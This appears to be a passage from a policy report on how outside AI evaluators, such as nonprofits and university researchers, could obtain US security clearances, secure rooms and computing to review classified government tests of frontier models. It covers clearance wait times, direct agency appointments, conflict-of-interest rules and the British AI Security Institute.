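Purdue's approach has an advantage because some questions can't be answered without classified evidence. If every university refused to look at it, the government would hear only from its own staff and its usual contractors. Arizona State University acknowledges that society can benefit from classified research, but warns that secrecy can conflict with a university's mission. A clearance also lets a university apply for more funding. In 2015, the chancellor of the University of Kansas told the regents that the Defense Department had billions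 of dollars in research funding that her university couldn't apply for without one.

Most AI reviews need no classified information, so Stanford's rule is an obstacle only for the few reviewers whose questions depend on government secrets.

### Laboratories kept apart from the campus

Some universities do a great deal of classified research but keep it off the main campus. In June 2002, a faculty committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) recommended that nobody do classified research on campus and that no student need a clearance for a thesis. *MIT Panel Urges Off-Campus Sites for Classified Research* reported that the committee also wanted the university to provide off-campus sites for faculty who wished to do such work. MIT already had a large one, Lincoln Laboratory. The committee's report, *In the Public Interest* (2002), records that the university had asked the committee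 to consider what professors' and graduate students' work there meant for the campus.

Lincoln Laboratory, in Lexington, Massachusetts, is part of MIT and a federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC), which MIT runs for the government under a long-term agreement. Its *Initial New Hire Onboarding Security Guidance* (2019) says that the laboratory has a Top Secret facility clearance and gets access to classified information through its contract with the Defense Department. MIT's *Export Compliance Management Plan* covers the main campus and several other sites but excludes Lincoln, because much of the laboratory's work is classified and its rules are much stricter.

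Johns Hopkins University has a similar arrangement. Its Applied Physics Laboratory is in Laurel, Maryland, away from the main campus in Baltimore. The laboratory is a university affiliated research centre (UARC), which has a long-term research relationship with the Defense Department.

A professor on MIT's main campus has the same employer as Lincoln Laboratory's staff, but that doesn't entitle her to see their classified work. She would have to join a Lincoln project that needed her and meet the usual conditions for access. She might well qualify if Lincoln were testing an AI model for the Air Force and wanted her to design part of the test, but not if she only wanted to know whether the Air Force's tests were any good.

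An academic reviewer also could not do the work on her own campus. MIT's *Working with Lincoln Laboratory* warns that research at the laboratory is limited to US citizens and other authorised US persons, which can exclude students and postdoctoral researchers, and that publication can be restricted. Separating the laboratory from the campus protects open research because it makes moving work between them inconvenient.

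A university with no such laboratory could create a separate body, such as a company or foundation, to hold the clearance. Millsaps and colleagues suggested this, but said the new body must be sufficiently independent of the university, financially and legally. The professor would then need a role in the new body as well as her university job. This might suit a university that expected regular classified projects, but it would be a lot of work for one AI review.

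### The request for a different process

Industry representatives have asked DCSA to reconsider how it analyses universities' structure. They made the request on 18 March 2026 at the National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC), where government and industry discuss the clearance rules for organisations. Jane Dinkel, speaking for the working group on vetting, said that universities operate differently from commercial businesses and shouldn't have to go through the same process.

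The minutes don't record a reply, and their list of action items doesn't include the request. DCSA's update at the meeting covered its new handbook and complaints about inconsistency between regions, but not universities. The only hint of its view is on the industry group's own slide, where the group wrote that DCSA is "aware" of the challenge (quotation marks in the original).

The group's minutes don't describe a better process. One modest change would be to let a board exclude whoever holds a particular seat, so that it wouldn't have to file new paperwork for each new trustee. Another would be to focus the questions about foreign ties on the people and departments that could affect the classified work. Both changes would carry some risk, since a university's central managers control its laboratories' budgets and staff. But DCSA already accepts that most trustees have no influence over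 classified contracts, and it could apply the same reasoning to an unrelated department's exchange programme.

The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, calls for faster clearances for people and facilities. It also calls for more contact between federally funded researchers and national security officials, "including at classified levels where appropriate", and less of the over-classification that keeps experts out. If agencies act on this, reducing over-classification would probably help university AI researchers most. A professor whose university won't accept classified work can't use a faster clearance, but she could read an unclassified version of the government's evaluation and discuss it with all of her students.

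## Clearing the reviewers and finding them a secure place to work

Even after the invented charity with the London grant gets its facility clearance, its five testers can't look at the agency's hacking tests until the government decides separately whether to clear each of them. If the testers need classified information to help negotiate the contract, the charity can submit them for clearance while DCSA is still processing the facility clearance. Otherwise, their processing may not start until the charity has been cleared.

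### One tester's clearance

One of the five is a network security specialist who has never worked for the government. Section 117.10 of the NISPOM, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the charity to first determine that access to classified information is essential to her work on the contract. Her work would clearly meet that standard if she ran the Secret tests and judged whether they understate a model's abilities, but not if she only charted unclassified results, even if her colleagues would like to talk freely in front of her.

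Like the radar firm's engineer, she proves her citizenship to the security officer and fills in Standard Form 86. The form asks about her past addresses and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, drug use and criminal record. The questions about foreign ties may take an AI researcher longest, because many people in the field have co-authors and friends abroad. Those ties don't automatically disqualify her, but leaving one out could look dishonest.

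If investigators need interviews, they focus on whatever might worry the officials who decide. Some agencies can also require a polygraph, and the contracting agency can ask for a financial disclosure form.

DCSA then decides whether she is eligible. According to the Information Security Oversight Office's minutes of the March 2026 meeting, 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favourably. The figure came from the director of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, whose lawyers review the government's statement of reasons before it can refuse a contractor's employee. In the previous year they reviewed 1,024 of these statements and rejected 90 as factually or legally inaccurate. The 98% includes people who already held clearances, so it may overstate a newcomer's chances, but for most applicants the wait is a bigger concern than refusal.

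Once she is eligible, she signs the nondisclosure agreement. The charity briefs her on how to handle classified information, who might try to get it from her, and what she has to report. She can then see the tests she needs for her work.

If some of the tests contain SCI, she needs another nomination and a formal briefing into the control system. Officials call this briefing indoctrination. Industry representatives complained in March that the military departments had made no progress in over a year on letting contractors do more of these briefings themselves. A Defense Department official replied that an Air Force pilot program had cut processing times by 60 to 80%, and promised to press the other services to copy it.

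### Whom an organisation can put forward

The charity can request clearances only for its own employees and consultants. A consultant works under contract to the charity, which pays her directly and treats her as an employee for security purposes. The charity can't request clearances for a professor who has volunteered to comment on a draft or for a subcontractor's staff. It ordinarily can't get a clearance for a non-citizen either, although the security agency can in rare cases grant limited access to a non-citizen with urgently needed skills if no suitable citizen is readily available.

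The NISPOM's ban on keeping a reserve of cleared staff applies here too. If the agency has asked for five testers, the charity can't put forward all 40 of its staff in case another agency needs testers later. It might be able to justify a sixth person if the contract required testing to continue when someone was ill, so it should ask the agency to include that requirement.

Once a recruit has accepted a written offer, the charity can start her clearance case before her first day, but only if she needs classified access as soon as she begins. The charity then commits to someone who may not get a clearance, and she may wait more than half a year to start the job. It would often be easier to hire her at once for unclassified work.

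### How long the decision takes

In the first quarter of the 2026 fiscal year (October to December 2025), industry applicants waited 156 days for a Secret clearance and 227 for Top Secret, ClearanceJobs reported. Those figures left out the slowest 10% of cases. DCSA has since begun to report the average for all cases, and ClearanceJobs published the new figures after the third quarter:

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
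|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

The change of method accounts for some of the increase, though nobody has published how much. The new figures are more useful to a charity because it can't assume its testers will be among the fastest 90%.

The decision now takes longer than the investigation. In March, DCSA said it had worked through a backlog of investigations, which sent many cases to the officials who decide them. By late February, about 12,000 industry cases were waiting for a decision, roughly twice as many as at the end of September. DCSA expected a significant improvement by the next quarter, but the decision was still the longest stage in later figures.

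The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees the government's reform of vetting, announced the fastest investigations in over a decade in its *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). They averaged 44 days for Secret clearances and 57 for Top Secret. These averages cover only the investigation, and only the fastest 90% of cases, so a nonprofit that planned on 57 days could wait six months longer.

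The outlook isn't clearly improving either. DCSA had over 152,000 unfinished investigations in the third quarter, up from 98,000 in January, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). Government agencies also have trouble getting people cleared. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps run the classified AI benchmark, had roughly 250 prospective hires waiting for clearances in September (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

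Official figures have also been wrong. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found that 86% of the timeliness figures it analysed for the 2024 fiscal year were inaccurate, a third of them by 20% or more. Most of the errors came from a calculation method that didn't follow the intelligence director's guidance and affected 95% of the clearances completed government-wide. Much of what officials told Congress and the public between 2020 and 2024 therefore understated the wait.

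Officials told GAO they had corrected the method for data from fiscal year 2025 onward, so the figures in the table shouldn't contain that error. But GAO had also recommended that the intelligence director's office start checking the reliability of agencies' data, and that recommendation was still open. GAO also found that nobody measures some of the time at the start of the process, so applicants may wait longer than the official figures show.

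### Fitting a clearance into 30 days

Suppose a developer gives the government a covered frontier model on 1 September 2027, and the 30 days allowed for testing before the trusted partners get it run until 1 October. If the charity requests its tester's clearance on 1 September and her case takes the average time, she will get Secret eligibility on 16 March 2028, 167 days after testing ends, or Top Secret eligibility on 1 May, 213 days after.

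An unusually quick case wouldn't help much. Even with the slowest cases left out, the investigation for a Secret clearance took 40 days in the third quarter, and the decision comes after that.

To be ready on 1 September, the tester would have to start the clearance process by 16 February for Secret or 1 January for Top Secret. These dates assume average waits, so a careful charity would start a few months earlier. But in January the charity and the agency may not know yet that the model will exist, and the rule against reserves prevents the charity from clearing people just in case.

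The charity therefore needs a standing contract that covers a series of models. If the agency merely promises to call when a model arrives, DCSA could reasonably say that nobody needs access to classified information yet. A better contract would give the testers classified work from the beginning, such as looking for flaws in the benchmark or running it on models that are already public. It should also state how many testers the agency wants and how quickly they must be available. The charity would then have a present need for each clearance, and its testers would already know the benchmark when the first unreleased model arrived.

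### Temporary eligibility

A tester might receive temporary eligibility while her full investigation continues, which could save the charity months. But the government doesn't have to grant it, and the charity can't count on getting it within 30 days.

The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of workers going through vetting can join their agency before a final decision, though only about half of agencies had sent it data. The preliminary decision that lets them start work doesn't allow them to see classified information. By the end of the 2028 fiscal year, agencies are supposed to make most of these preliminary decisions within 25 days for Secret posts and 45 days for Top Secret posts. Even if the charity's testers got temporary eligibility that quickly, they would have five days left with a model at the Secret tier and none at the Top Secret tier.

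Temporary eligibility also covers less. With temporary Secret eligibility, a tester can't see NATO information, communications security information (which concerns how the government protects its messages), or the nuclear weapons data that an interim facility clearance excludes. The authority that controls SCI decides whether she can see it. If an agency wanted her to check a model's ability to attack encrypted military networks, she might be barred from reading much of the relevant material.

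The charity could also lose her in the middle of a test if the government withdrew her temporary eligibility, so at least two people should know how to run each test.

### When the contract ends or the tester moves

A tester's access ends when she no longer needs it, but her eligibility can continue. If the agency has no classified work for her between one model and the next, the charity can end her access and later restore it without another investigation. She must have stayed at the charity and remained eligible, her last investigation must still be current and thorough enough, and no new adverse information about her may have emerged. The charity must keep reporting any such information while her access is suspended. It can therefore manage gaps in a standing contract, provided it keeps its own facility clearance.

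If she takes a job at another cleared organisation, the government should reuse her existing investigation unless it learns of something serious that it hasn't already considered. The Performance Accountability Council reports that DCSA takes about two days to approve such a transfer within the Defense Department, for a job at the same level or below. Her new employer must have classified work for her, and she must establish need-to-know again, because access to one agency's hacking tests doesn't entitle her to see another's.

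Some transfers take much longer. Nearly a million people in industry are enrolled in continuous vetting, in which automated checks alert officials to events such as an arrest. According to ClearanceJobs, an unresolved alert can stop someone from moving to a new contract, and industry representatives told DCSA they had no reliable estimate of how long officials take to resolve one.

A reviewer who moves to an organisation with no facility clearance loses access to classified information. If her eligibility lapses while she is there, she needs a new decision before she can return to classified work. The nondisclosure agreement still binds her, so she can't put what she learned in a paper for her new employer.

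An evaluator can save time by hiring people who are already eligible for a clearance and using the transfer rules. The ban on reserves doesn't prevent this, because it applies to requests for new clearances. A former NSA hacker might be able to start within days of the contract. But an evaluator that recruited only from agencies and defence contractors would lose some of the outside perspective that made it worth consulting.

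### What a nonprofit's own security covers

The charity's testers will read the Secret material at the agency's offices. If they wanted to take it back to the charity's offices, the charity would need more than the confidentiality measures AI evaluators already have.

Those measures can be strict. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information restricted to particular staff. Staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating it can see what it writes. METR checks the backgrounds and references of job candidates. New staff practise answering awkward questions, because even confirming that METR doesn't have access to a model can reveal information.

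The limits on who sees a model's output are much like need-to-know, but METR decides for itself whom to trust and how to protect the material. It has a SOC 2 Type I certification, which means an outside auditor assessed the design of its controls at a single point in time. That may reassure an AI developer, but it doesn't give METR government approval to store Secret documents.

In a security report published on 31 August, METR (2026) described two incidents. In March, a researcher put an app on a personal cloud server, and a flaw in the app silently turned off its login check. Attackers stole a key to public AI models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR didn't notice at first, partly because its evaluations often use models very heavily. In May, other attackers probed METR's public systems while a bug left some unpublished output from private models accessible.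 METR found no sign that anyone had taken it.

METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal systems and tightened its rules on personal servers. It deserves credit for publishing the details. Under a classified contract, though, an incident like the one in March could have had much more serious consequences. If the server had held classified information, METR would have had to report the loss to the government and would probably have needed the agency's permission to publish anything about the incident.

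### Safes, secure rooms and SCIFs

The charity can keep classified material only if the government requires it to store the material and DCSA separately approves the storage. An approved safe in a suitable office can be enough for a few Secret documents. Equipment too big for a safe, such as a rack of servers, needs a secure room. Since January 2026, contractors have been able to approve some of these rooms themselves by following DCSA's procedures, which should save time.

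Small administrative problems can still delay a newcomer. According to the Information Security Oversight Office, one participant at the March meeting wrote that her company had spent more than a year trying to get the government account code it needed to buy a new safe. The company had a contract that showed the need and a letter from the contracting officer allowing the purchase.

SCI has to stay in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room or building that the government has accredited for it. The requirements include rules on walls, locks, alarms, soundproofing and stray electronic signals, which a spy could use to reconstruct what is on a screen. Industry representatives said in March that accreditation was taking 12 to 18 months. In their slides, they attributed this to a backlog at one accrediting organisation, which they didn't name, so others may be faster. They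 also complained that agencies interpret the rules on stray signals differently, and that a new risk assessment tool seemed likely to rate every case as high-risk, which could force companies to spend heavily on refitting rooms that were already good enough.

Published prices for a SCIF are hard to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces* says that building a classified facility takes a small company or university several years and often costs too much. The paper argues for a change in the law, but it also cites a survey of more than 800 companies in which 44% called access to classified environments the greatest barrier to working with the government.

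*SCIF Space OT* (2026), a tender from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), gives a rough idea of the sums involved. It asked companies to provide trial SCIF space that at least two organisations could use at once, and capped the total value of all the trials at $2 million, half the invented charity's reserve. That isn't the price of building a SCIF, because the budget was for a trial and bidders could offer space they already had.

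### Computers that can run large models

AI testers need a suitable computer as well as a secure room. DCSA must authorise any system that a contractor under its supervision uses to handle classified information. In March it said that authorisation took 64 days on average, against a limit of 90, and that about 4,550 such systems were active. The average covers systems of every kind, and a cluster of AI chips could easily take longer than a few office computers.

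The hardware the charity needs depends on the model's size. A model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a neural network, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, so the charity would need eight of them to hold one copy, with a little memory left for running it. A test in which several copies attack a computer network together could need several times as many chips, plus computers to simulate the network.

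Mistakes with this equipment can be expensive. If a tester accidentally copies a classified result onto an unclassified server, the agency that owns the information can order the charity to destroy the drives.

A charity that buys the hardware still needs access to the model. Evaluators usually send their questions to a developer's computers over the internet, which they can't do from a classified system. Few developers would give a charity its own copy of an unreleased model, and those that might would want to know a lot about the charity's security. The developer could more realistically place the model in a government environment, as Anthropic did for the nuclear weapons specialists. The testers would then work there and bring their own test software, if the agency approved it.

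The charity can also do most of its computing outside the agency's secure room. It could run its own unclassified hacking tests on ordinary servers, then bring the results into the room and compare them with the classified results. Inside, it would need a desk and an agency computer rather than a cluster of chips. This wouldn't work if the testers had to change the classified tests and rerun them, but it would be enough for a first check of whether the agency had underestimated a model.

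### Sharing a secure room

Congress supported giving small organisations access to shared secure space in the defence act for the 2018 fiscal year and the intelligence act for 2022, but the Federation of American Scientists found little measurable progress. The Federation proposed a pilot programme in which an independent company would run secure rooms and networks for several organisations, much as WeWork rents out desks.

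The defence act for the 2025 fiscal year included a pilot of this kind, according to the defence industry association NDIA. This is the programme that may let universities rent classified systems. It isn't clear that a charity could use it. The Federation's draft covered small businesses, universities and "nontraditional" contractors, and an evaluator might have qualified as the last of these. But the March minutes describe the pilot as one for small defence contractors and universities, so a charity should check that it is eligible before planning to use it.

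DCSA has announced a system for shared sites that stores no data on the premises and connects several services under one authorisation. The Defense Department's representative at the March meeting expected services of this kind to resolve up to 70% of the issues in MITRE's study. That estimate looks optimistic, because participants in the study also complained about foreign influence reviews and forms, which shared sites would not shorten.

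In early September, the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, announced the newest scheme, a Secure Space Network of about 50 mobile SCIFs around the country. Burkhart, McCarthy and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mobile SCIF Network Will Expand Classified Opportunities for Cleared Contractors* that the department will put the SCIFs at military bases and other sites, including centres that advise small businesses on government contracts. An organisation still needs a facility clearance to use one, but a non-possessing clearance is enough. The department hasn't made clear whether users will have to pay.

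A mobile SCIF near the charity's office could save its testers a long trip to the agency. The agency would still have to allow its material to be taken there, and it is unclear from the announcement whether the promised "related information systems" could run a large AI model.

Some shared rooms may also need clearer legal standing. H.R. 6326, a bill in the Congress that ends in January 2027, calls for a proposal to designate shared commercial facilities as valid workplaces for every type of classified work the Defense Department authorises. It also calls for considering whether trained military staff could review construction plans for SCIFs, which might reduce the accreditation backlog.

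For a single review, the charity would do best to use the agency's own rooms and computers. It should settle the details before signing the contract, including how many desks its testers will have, when they can use them and whether the agency can run the models they need.

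## Having an agency clear the reviewer directly

The charity's testers depend on its facility clearance because they see the agency's secrets as the charity's employees. If the agency appointed one of them as its own adviser, she could see the same material even if the charity had no clearance. A facility clearance is the usual path for outsiders, but a direct appointment is often more practical when the agency needs only one expert for one question.

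The NISPOM, in the Code of Federal Regulations, does not prevent an agency from clearing a reviewer directly. Under section 117.2(b)(1), nothing in the rule limits an agency's authority to give access to classified information under its control to "any individual designated by them". Such access falls outside the industrial programme. Under section 117.10(m)(5), a contracting agency likewise clears its own consultants under its own procedures.

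Whether the reviewer's employer needs a facility clearance depends on whom the agency engages. If CAISSI hires METR to check a classified evaluation, METR is performing a classified contract and needs a facility clearance. If CAISSI appoints a METR researcher as its own consultant, METR has no part in the classified work and gets none of the information, so the researcher can't discuss it with her colleagues there. If an agency appointed six METR researchers one at a time to do what was really METR's project, its lawyers would probably object.

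If an agency cleared the tester directly, it wouldn't be judging the invented charity, so the charity's London grant and British board member wouldn't matter. The tester would still have to report her own foreign contacts on Standard Form 86.

### The authority agencies use instead

Agencies clear their own people under Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995. After a background investigation, the agency's head or a designated official decides whether the person is eligible (Federal Register, 1995). The other conditions are the same as for a contractor's employee. A 1994 law (govinfo) required the President to set access procedures that bind every agency, so an agency can't skip the investigation for a professor it trusts.

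The order defines "employee" broadly enough to include experts and consultants to an agency, people assigned to it from elsewhere, and anyone else who, in the agency head's judgment, acts on its behalf. A reviewer who wants to check the agency's work for the public isn't acting on its behalf, so to count as an employee she would need the agency to want her advice.

The order is slightly more flexible than the NISPOM about timing. It requires an agency's need to be demonstrable and foreseeable, which might let the agency clear a consultant now for models it expects to test next year. An agency can also clear someone for a temporary need, such as work on a single classified project, if it sets an end point and limits the person's access to that project. Neither provision speeds up the investigation.

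An agency can give a reviewer access only to its own files in this way. If CAISSI appointed the reviewer, the NSA would still have to agree before she could see its threshold for covered frontier models.

### Forms of appointment

LawAI, the Institute for Law and AI, compared ways of bringing AI experts into government for short periods in *Building AI Surge Capacity*, published in November 2025. An outside reviewer would most likely use one of these:

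| Appointment | Legal basis | Who qualifies | Time limit | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert or consultant | 5 U.S.C. 3109 | Anyone with the expertise | None for as-needed work; yearly renewals up to half-time; two years above that | Up to about $163,000 a year at 2025 rates, or none |
| Temporary faculty appointment | 5 CFR 213.3102(o) | Faculty of an accredited college or university | 130 working days a year | Government pay scale |
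| Critical hiring need | 5 CFR 213.3102(i)(2) | Anyone who can meet the need | 30 days, renewable once in 12 months | Government pay scale |
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignment | 5 U.S.C. 3371–3376 | Staff of universities, FFRDCs and eligible nonprofits | Two years, extendable to four | Negotiable between agency and employer |
| Advisory committee member | Federal Advisory Committee Act, or the committee's own law | Anyone the agency or the President appoints | Usually a two-year committee charter, renewable | Often expenses only |

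The consultant appointment probably suits an academic reviewer best, because she can keep her job and work only when the agency needs her. But consultants can't do the work of the agency's regular employees or fill in during staff shortages. CAISSI already employs people to test models, so it couldn't appoint her to help with the next evaluation. It could ask her whether its tests miss something, which is closer to the work an outside reviewer wants. She could lead that project but not supervise federal staff.

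Agencies have to spend time checking that each appointment stays within these limits. They may also have no regular way of finding people, so an academic may have to know the right official. An audit of the Federal Trade Commission, which had nine unpaid experts in the 2021 fiscal year, found that it had no documented process for recruiting them.

The 30-day appointment for a critical hiring need is as long as the government's testing period for a covered frontier model. An agency could use the appointment to bring in a tester when a model arrives, but only if the tester already has a clearance.

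### Lending a reviewer to the government

Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university or nonprofit can lend an employee to a federal agency. The employee must have worked for the university or nonprofit for at least 90 days.

According to LawAI, a nonprofit must prove to the agency that it is a registered 501(c)(3) charity, and LawAI expects METR and Redwood Research to be eligible. The statute also requires that one of the nonprofit's principal functions be to offer advisory, research, educational or development services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. METR might have to explain how it meets this requirement, since much of its work is for AI developers and the public. Goodfire, one of the four assessors that OpenAI admitted in November, can't lend staff because it is a company, and an independent researcher may have no employer to lend them.

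A nonprofit can't get its eligibility certified until it has a candidate for an assignment. Once an agency certifies the nonprofit, the certification is permanent and other agencies may accept it, so the first assignment is likely to be the slowest. Arranging an assignment typically takes three to six months and can take a year.

The agency and the employer can divide the cost however they like. METR could keep paying its researcher while she spent two days a week at CAISSI, which would help a centre with so little money. A foundation could also fund her salary through METR. That could lower the cost for a willing agency, but it wouldn't create a government need.

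Either side can end the assignment at any time, and it ends automatically if the researcher leaves her employer. LawAI worries that employers will call people back in an emergency. If a dangerous new model appeared, METR might want its best tester back for its own investigation just when CAISI needed her.

### Conflicts of interest

Consultants and people on loan generally come under the federal ethics rules, even if the government doesn't pay them. It is a crime for them to take a substantial part in a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances, or those of their spouse or outside employer. A METR researcher therefore couldn't help CAISI decide whether to give METR a contract. If her husband owned shares in Anthropic, she might have to stay out of an evaluation of a Claude model. Unvested stock can also create a conflict, which matters because many evaluators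 used to work for developers. Agencies can sometimes grant waivers.

An agency can relax some of the other rules by designating an appointee a special government employee, though the designation does not itself hire her. Before she starts, the agency must estimate in good faith that she will work no more than 130 of the next 365 days. She can then draw her ordinary salary for days when the government also pays her, and she has more freedom to accept fees for teaching, speaking and writing. Most people with this status sit on federal boards.

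Even after her appointment ends, the reviewer can never represent anyone else before the government on a matter involving specific parties, such as a particular contract or research programme, if she took a substantial part in it as an official. According to LawAI, MIT's lawyers read this more strictly and say that a professor who was substantially involved in a matter as a special government employee can't work on the same matter back at MIT. LawAI suspects that they are being extra cautious. A professor who hopes to continue the research on campus should ask her own university how it interprets the rule before she accepts the appointment.

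These personal rules generally don't apply to a contractor's staff, so a nonprofit's employees face fewer personal restrictions if it gets a facility clearance. The agency still has to watch for conflicts of interest in the organisation as a whole.

### Advisory committees and JASON

An advisory committee can examine classified evidence if its members have clearances. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires balanced membership and normally requires open meetings, but an agency can close a meeting to discuss classified matters. Committees give advice and don't usually run tests. A member could question NSA officials about their benchmark if the committee's task covered it, but probably couldn't run the benchmark.

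A suitable committee also has to exist. The Department of Homeland Security had an AI Safety and Security Board, with members from AI companies, infrastructure operators and universities, until the government disbanded it in March 2025.

The best-known scientific precedent is JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists that has advised the government on defence and other technical problems since 1960. JASON chooses its own members, who spend part of each summer on studies that agencies request. Some of these studies are classified, but others are public, including a 2017 report for the Defense Department on AI.

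JASON's members, though, usually get their access through MITRE rather than by becoming agency consultants. MITRE, the nonprofit that also ran the BRIDGES consortium, has managed the group for decades. It hires the members as consultants and agencies pay MITRE for their studies, so the scientists work through an organisation that already has a facility clearance. This lets the group keep control of its membership, but it still needs a government customer. In 2019 the Defense Department ended its contract for JASON, and the National Nuclear Security Administration stepped in to keep the group going.

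### The programme for critical infrastructure

The Department of Homeland Security also shares classified cybersecurity information with employees of private organisations that own or operate critical infrastructure, such as banks and power plants. It does this through its Classified Critical Infrastructure Protection Program, which is described in the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program (NISP)* (2018). A bank might use the program to learn how a foreign government was trying to break into its payment system.

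The process is simpler than getting a facility clearance. An executive signs a security agreement with the department, and the organisation names a cleared contact to keep its records. Under section 117.22 of the NISPOM, the department itself takes on duties like those of a security officer.

The approval isn't equivalent to a facility clearance, and an organisation can't use it to take on classified contracts. The programme accepts only organisations that don't need to store classified information and have no other classified contract or existing eligibility.

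METR would probably meet all three of those conditions, since it has no known classified work, but it doesn't own or operate critical infrastructure. It could cite section 117.22, which refers more loosely to sharing information with "certain private sectors or non-federal partners". But the section's stated purpose is still to share cybersecurity information among critical infrastructure partners, so a group that tests AI models would qualify only under a strained reading.

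A university that runs a hospital has a better claim, because hospitals are critical infrastructure. Its head of network security might join to learn about threats to the hospital's computers. But that wouldn't give an AI professor at the same university a reason to see the government's benchmark.

The programme could still matter to AI reviewers indirectly. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps run the benchmark, is part of the Department of Homeland Security, and infrastructure companies are the most likely trusted partners. Officials could use the programme to warn a power company about what a new model could do to its network. An evaluator the company had hired for advice would get only the unclassified part of the warning.

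### Hiring experts in an emergency

LawAI studied whether the government could bring in AI experts within days or weeks of a crisis, such as the theft of a powerful model or an AI agent spreading across networks. Its researchers examined the hiring laws and interviewed people in government, industry, universities and nonprofits. They concluded that most of the necessary expertise is outside government and that the current hiring system is too slow to bring it in.

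Even the faster forms of hiring routinely take three to six months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to SCI often takes close to a year. Temporary clearances can save several months, but some agencies restrict them so heavily that they are of little use.

Experts told the researchers that even people who already have a clearance may wait weeks or months for another agency to accept it. DCSA reports two days for transfers within the Defense Department. The longer wait between agencies suggests that a reviewer with a defense clearance shouldn't expect to start at CAISSI the same week.

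Past drug use is another obstacle. Agencies share written guidelines, but according to the interviews, some have almost no tolerance for it, while others may overlook use from several years ago. Hiring managers may also find it hard to judge AI researchers, especially good ones without advanced degrees. The study's account of the law is more reliable than its account of agencies' practices, which is based largely on these interviews. The study also covers only US citizens, so it leaves out many people who do this work.

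Its most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. The government would recruit experts from companies, universities and nonprofits, clear them in advance and let them keep working in their usual jobs until it needed them. They would serve as special government employees and train together, perhaps twice a year. The study considers several possible homes for the corps, including the White House and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI. Homeland Security has experience with emergencies, but several researchers at leading AI companies said they would be less willing to work for it.

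The other proposals are more modest:

- Agencies would list the AI security experts they already employ.
- They would add emergency clauses to contracts and sign some contracts before a crisis.
- Congress would create a new form of hiring for AI security experts, or let companies lend staff as universities and nonprofits can. The government's personnel office could also create a new category of temporary appointment without waiting for Congress.
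- Agencies would make more use of temporary clearances and treat past drug use more consistently.
- They would hire and train recruiters who understand AI.

A reserve corps would make the 30-day testing period less of a problem, because its members would already have clearances when a model arrived. It would do less for outside scrutiny, because the government would call on reservists in an emergency it had recognised, whereas an independent reviewer may be most useful when officials think nothing is wrong.

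### How Britain does it

Britain has dealt with part of the problem by employing evaluators directly. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. In October 2024, AISI argued that state-backed evaluators are especially well placed to assess national security risks. An evaluator inside government can compare a model's answers with secret information without her employer needing a separate clearance.

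British academics and charities outside the institute are in much the same position as American ones. They can't apply for security vetting themselves and need a government department or an approved organisation to sponsor them. But a British specialist who wants to do this work has an obvious employer to apply to in the institute, which is much better funded than CAISSI.

The institute also publishes a lot. In July 2026, a month after the White House told the American centre to stop publishing, AISI released the two bodies' joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. This suggests that people working inside government don't have to work entirely in secret.

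It does mean working for the government. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser, according to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The institute checks AI developers on the public's behalf, but it is less well placed to check the ministers it answers to.

### What the reviewer gives up

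An American appointee accepts similar terms. The agency chooses the question and receives the answer, and she may need its permission to publish anything about the work. Suppose the NSA appoints a professor to examine its threshold for covered frontier models, and she concludes that the threshold would miss a dangerous model. She can tell the NSA, but if officials disagree, she can't publish the classified evidence or give it to a newspaper. If she thinks they are hiding something improper, she can use the legal channels to an inspector general or Congress, but these aren't designed to settle ordinary scientific disagreements.

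She can keep some independence. If her university keeps paying her, the agency can't pressure her by threatening her income. Before she starts, she can ask for a written description of the task and for agreement on what she may say publicly about her role. The agency might let her say that she advised it and disagreed with the result. If it won't, she should consider whether officials could use her name to reassure people about a decision she opposed.

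If METR lent a researcher to CAISI, it couldn't describe her work there as a METR review, because METR wouldn't have seen the evidence or approved the conclusions. It might also have to take her off its own evaluations of the same models, because once she knew which hacking techniques the government tests for, she might reveal some of them by helping to design a public test.

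## Working through an organisation that is already cleared

A reviewer can also gain access to classified evidence through an organisation that already does classified work for the government, such as a defence contractor or a national laboratory. The organisation has a contract, cleared managers and often a secure room, so the reviewer doesn't have to persuade an agency to set up a new arrangement. But she will be working on someone else's contract, and the organisation that brings her in may favour a particular conclusion.

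### Joining as a subcontractor

Suppose a defence contractor tests AI models for the Air Force on a classified network and wants the invented charity to design the hacking tests. Under section 117.17 of the NISPOM, in the Code of Federal Regulations, the contractor can ask for the charity's facility clearance. The process would go roughly like this:

1. The contractor determines that the charity's share of the work needs classified information. If the Air Force's security requirements call for its permission to use a subcontractor, the contractor gets that first.
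2. The contractor writes a security specification for the subcontract, based on the one the Air Force attached to the main contract.
3. It asks DCSA to start the charity's clearance, and states the level, any need for storage and a full justification.
4. DCSA vets the charity's managers and foreign ties, just as it would if an agency were the sponsor.
5. The charity requests its testers' clearances itself, because a contractor can't request them for a subcontractor's employees.

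The Air Force pays the contractor, which pays the charity and decides what it does within the limits of the main contract.

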